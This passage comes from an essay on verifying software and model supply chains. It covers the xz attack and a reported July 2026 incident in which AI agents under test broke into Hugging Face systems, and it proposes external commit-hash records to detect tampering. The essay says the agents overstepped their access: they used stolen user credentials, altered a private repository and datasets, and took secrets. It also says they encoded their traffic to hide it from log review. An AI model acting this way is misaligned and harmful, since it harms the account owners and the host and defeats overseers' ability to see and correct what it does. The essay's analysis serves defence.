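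Comparing the xz package with its public source would have shown the extra script on the first day. A developer exposed the Ultralytics attack by making that comparison. But packages like the one for xz normally contain files that aren't in the source, because maintainers generate build scripts and add them just before release. Differences were therefore expected, and finding the malicious one meant looking through thousands of lines of generated code.

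Signature checks and rebuilds would not have caught the attack either. The signature was valid because the maintainer had the authority to sign releases. Rebuilding the program from the package would have given the same result every time, because the package was the declared input and already contained the script. To catch this attack, a checker would have had to regenerate the extra files from the public source and compare them with those in the package.

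Quantised models have the same weakness, because a GGUF file always differs from the developer's release.

### Whether the July 2026 intrusion changed any models

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that the company hosts. But it described the company's own software (container images and published packages) as "verified clean".

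Hugging Face had a list of expected digests against which to check its own software. It published a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the published images and packages matched those digests, and a review of the company's source code found no unauthorised changes. The summary mentions no such comparison for the models, datasets and Spaces that users had uploaded.

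For those, the finding seems to rest mainly on records of what the agents did. Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. This evidence is useful but depends on the records being complete and readable, and the agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding.

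OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that on 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and shared the credentials with other agents. On 13 July agents altered one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and opened a request to merge a change. The request was closed and the branch deleted before anything reached users. These events fit the review's finding if Hugging Face counted only changes that remained.

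Agents also wrote to public datasets, which they used to pass commands and store results. OpenAI describes one agent repurposing a public dataset repository to hold private data it had taken. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, an outside analysis of public statistics about the site, reported that agents had also added files to datasets owned by "huggingchat", an official Hugging Face account. This was tampering in the ordinary sense if those datasets already existed and other people used them, but not if the agents had created them for their own purposes.

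It is still unlikely that the agents altered well-known models. They were looking for the answers to their test tasks, and changing a model's weights would not have helped. OpenAI also has its own records of what its agents did, so Hugging Face is not the only source of evidence, but both companies have an interest in the answer. noze noted that nobody independent had yet confirmed Hugging Face's account. OpenAI also brought in outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, but their job was to check OpenAI's own findings and its models' behaviour.

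Anyone who downloaded a model before 9 July can confirm the result for that model by comparing their copy's digest with that of the current file. A match shows that the model is unchanged, whatever happened inside Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have done this for a large share of the site's models.

An outside record of digests would have made it possible for nearly every public model. The record could be small, because it needs only the commit hash of each repository's "main" branch. At 40 characters each, the hashes for all 3.27 million repositories that Düzgün scanned would take up about 130 megabytes, plus the names. Suppose a university had saved such a list on 8 July and another on 14 July. Each repository would then fall into one of three groups:

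| Commit hash on 14 July | What it would show | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on 8 July | No published change to the files in that branch | Nothing, as long as downloads match the hash |
| Different, with the old revision still in the history | Somebody added one or more revisions | Ask the owner about each one |
| Different, with the old revision missing | Somebody rewrote the history | Investigate first, although owners sometimes do this themselves |

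The record works because each commit hash covers the previous revision's hash and the digests of the large files. An intruder with full control of the host could rewrite a file, its digest and the entire history, but could not make the new history produce the old commit hash.

For most models, "no evidence of tampering" could then have become confirmation that nothing had changed. For the rest, Hugging Face would have had a list of owners to contact. Without it, a change made with one of the 14 stolen logins looks exactly like an update by the owner, and only the owner can tell them apart.

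The record would not have shown whether the host sent a doctored file to one particular user during those days. Someone other than Hugging Face would also have had to keep it, because the agents gained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and nobody could fully trust a list stored there. Entering each list in a witnessed public log would prevent the university from altering it later.

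### A tally of causes

| Case | Main cause | Time before discovery | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for 1.1.1.1 | Unread entry | 18 months | Outsiders reported them |
| jabber.ru | Unread entry | Six months | A certificate expired |
| UnrealIRCd | Shared upstream | Seven months | Unclear |
| Malicious Go package | Shared upstream | Over three years | A scan of the installed code |
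| Model on Ollama | No one comparing, or no one acting, at the host | At least two days after the public report | An outsider compared digests |
| xz | No one comparing | Five weeks | Slow logins |
| Hugging Face | Missing reference | Not settled | Not settled |

Two cases fall under unread entries, two under a shared upstream source, two under a missing comparison and one under a missing reference. UnrealIRCd could also count as a missing comparison, because the correct digest was in a mailing-list archive the whole time. These counts don't show how common each cause is, since they cover only a few well-known incidents.

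In every case except Hugging Face, the evidence was already public. Someone can read a log entry or compare two files late and still learn what happened. Nobody can now make a complete record of the models on Hugging Face as they stood on 8 July 2026, so for many of them the only remaining evidence is the copies people happened to keep.
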